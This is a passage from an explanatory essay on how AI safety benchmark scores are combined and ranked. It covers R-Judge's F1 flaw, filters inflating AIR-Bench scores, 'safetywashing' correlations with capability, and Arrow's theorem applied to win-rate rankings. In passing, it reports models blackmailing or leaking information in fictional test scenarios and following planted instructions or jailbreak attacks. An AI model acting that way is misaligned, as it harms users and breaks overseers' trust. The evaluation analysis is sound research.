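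Publishing separate results lets everyone see what the developer left undone, though the developer still has an incentive to do the easy work first. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a developer can still neglect a difficult category.

Some scores reward a model that makes no distinctions at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models whether records of agents' actions are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. If a share $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

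$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690. That beats five of the 21 models tested, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Averaging the accuracy on safe and unsafe records would give the program only 0.5, the same as guessing. So a better formula can fix this particular problem while keeping a single number.

A high score may also come from something other than the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of AIR-Bench, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 because filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. These scores don't measure how the two models would respond to a harmful prompt that got past the filters. Among models scored on their own behavior, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest score, 0.89.

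### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score may also rise just because models are getting better at everything. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on 26 chat models. They combined the results of a dozen knowledge and reasoning tests into one capability score, chosen to best capture the differences between models. Then they calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking, from −100% (reversed) to 100% (identical).

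| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| BBQ, questions whose text gives the answer | Reading without bias | 77% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not assuming a stereotype | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

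For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with each other, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as strongly correlated with capability as ordinary capability tests are. Ren and colleagues call presenting general progress as progress on safety "safetywashing". A composite score's correlation with capability depends on its mix of tests, and even BBQ alone contains two kinds of questions that shift this correlation in opposite directions.

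Those models are now old, and newer work finds weaker links when the tests measure behavior instead of knowledge. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models tend to choose harmful actions and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of model quality. Wang and colleagues compared knowledge tests with other results for about 20 models from 2024 and 2025. Models that knew more did better at ordinary agent tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but hardly any better at resisting attacks designed to get past their safeguards (0.08). They were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (−0.44 between knowledge and safe behavior). In a larger group of about 40 models, knowledge had a correlation of 0.34 with resisting attacks and −0.16 with safe behavior in the fictional scenarios, so neither relationship looks settled.

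The objection is therefore strongest against composite scores that include tests of knowledge, such as TrustLLM, and weaker against averages of attack success rates. It also matters less to buyers, who have little reason to care whether safety research or general skill made a product safer, than to someone judging whether safety research is working. Yu and colleagues add that greater capability can justify a worse rating. For example, GPT-5 might help design a weapon, while the much older GPT-2 couldn't.

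Tests of safe behavior can rank the same models differently, which may be the larger problem for a single number. Wang and colleagues ran three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm, scoring 0.89 out of 1. But it resisted planted instructions only 32% of the time, the second-worst result, and recognized only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe, the worst result. The model is small, so its good AgentHarm score may partly reflect a lack of skill.

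Scores on closely related tests were more strongly correlated. AgentHarm and a test of harmful replies under attack had a correlation of 0.72 after an adjustment for knowledge, probably because both measure willingness to help with harmful requests. Averaging those two would hide less than averaging either with a test of planted instructions. But correlations from a few models are unreliable. When Wang and colleagues had only seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm had a strong negative correlation (−0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

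### Ranking models by wins

One way to avoid adding unlike rates is to compare models two at a time within each harm category. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Only the order of the models within each category affects the win rate, so one category can count replies while another counts agent runs.

However, the ranking of two models can then depend on which other models are in the test. For example, Model A might beat Model B in four of the five categories but lose to it on weapons. If the test also includes weaker models that do worse than both in those four categories but fall between them on weapons, each of these models loses to A in four categories and to B in all five. Enough of them can move B ahead of A.

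| Models in the test | A's wins | B's wins |
|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| A, B and three weaker models | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| A, B and four weaker models | 20 of 25 | 21 of 25 |

Adding four models moves B ahead of A, even though neither model's responses have changed. B's developer could cause this by entering four weak models of its own.

A cleverer way of counting wouldn't fully solve the problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about elections that also applies here, with harm categories as the voters and models as the candidates. Suppose a rule turns the categories' rankings into one overall ranking, and there are at least three models and two categories. We might want the rule to meet four conditions:

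1. It produces a consistent order whatever the categories' rankings are.
2. If every category ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
3. The order of two models depends only on how the categories rank those two.
4. No single category always decides the order.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions. Win rates break the third, as the example shows. Ranking one model above another whenever it wins in most categories breaks the first. If three models rank X-Y-Z in one category, Y-Z-X in a second and Z-X-Y in a third, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each in two of the three categories.

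A regulator might be willing to give up the fourth condition. Letting one voter decide every election would be unfair to the other voters, but harm categories don't need to be treated equally. Ranking models by their weapons results and using the other categories only to break ties meets the first three conditions. But tiny differences in weapons results, which may be due to chance, would then outweigh large differences in every other category.

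The theorem doesn't apply to averages, because they use the size of each rate as well as the order. Adding other models can't change whether model A has a better average across categories than model B, because each average depends only on that model's own rates. But averages, unlike win rates, treat percentage points in different categories as comparable.

Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied Arrow's theorem to machine-learning benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). They studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more a benchmark's tasks disagreed about which models were best, the more its overall ranking shifted after changes that should have been irrelevant, such as adding weak models to a combined ranking. This is a problem for scores that combine different kinds of harm, because evaluators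 include several categories so that they can reveal different weaknesses.

### A total published with its parts

A middle position is to publish a composite score together with its weights, the category results, the sampling uncertainty and the range of scores under other reasonable weights. For the two-model example, the summary might look like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Category average | 15.8% | 11.0% |
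| Sampling uncertainty (95%) | About 11–20% | About 9–15% |
| Range if the weight on weapons is between 2% and 20% | 8.1–15.8% | 11.0–13.5% |
| Worst category | Weapons, 50% | Sexual content, 20% |

The third row divides the remaining weight equally among the other four categories. The publisher could also state the break-even weight in one sentence: "B is safer if weapons count for more than 11.5% of the score, and A is safer if they count for less." A nontechnical reader can understand that sentence, and it is more useful than B's score of 11.0%.

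Wang and colleagues likewise recommend that anyone reporting a safety score also report what it measures, how it was calculated and which models were compared. Ren and colleagues would add the score's correlation with general capability.

One objection to publishing a total is that people will quote it and ignore the rest, as some did with the Future of Life Institute's grades. A publisher can reduce that risk by declining to rank two models when their order depends on which reasonable weights are used, and by withholding a good overall grade from any model that misses the minimum standard for a grave harm. Model A's developer would then have no favorable number to advertise. Buyers who want a winner would not get one in close cases, but they would whenever one model led under all the reasonable weights.
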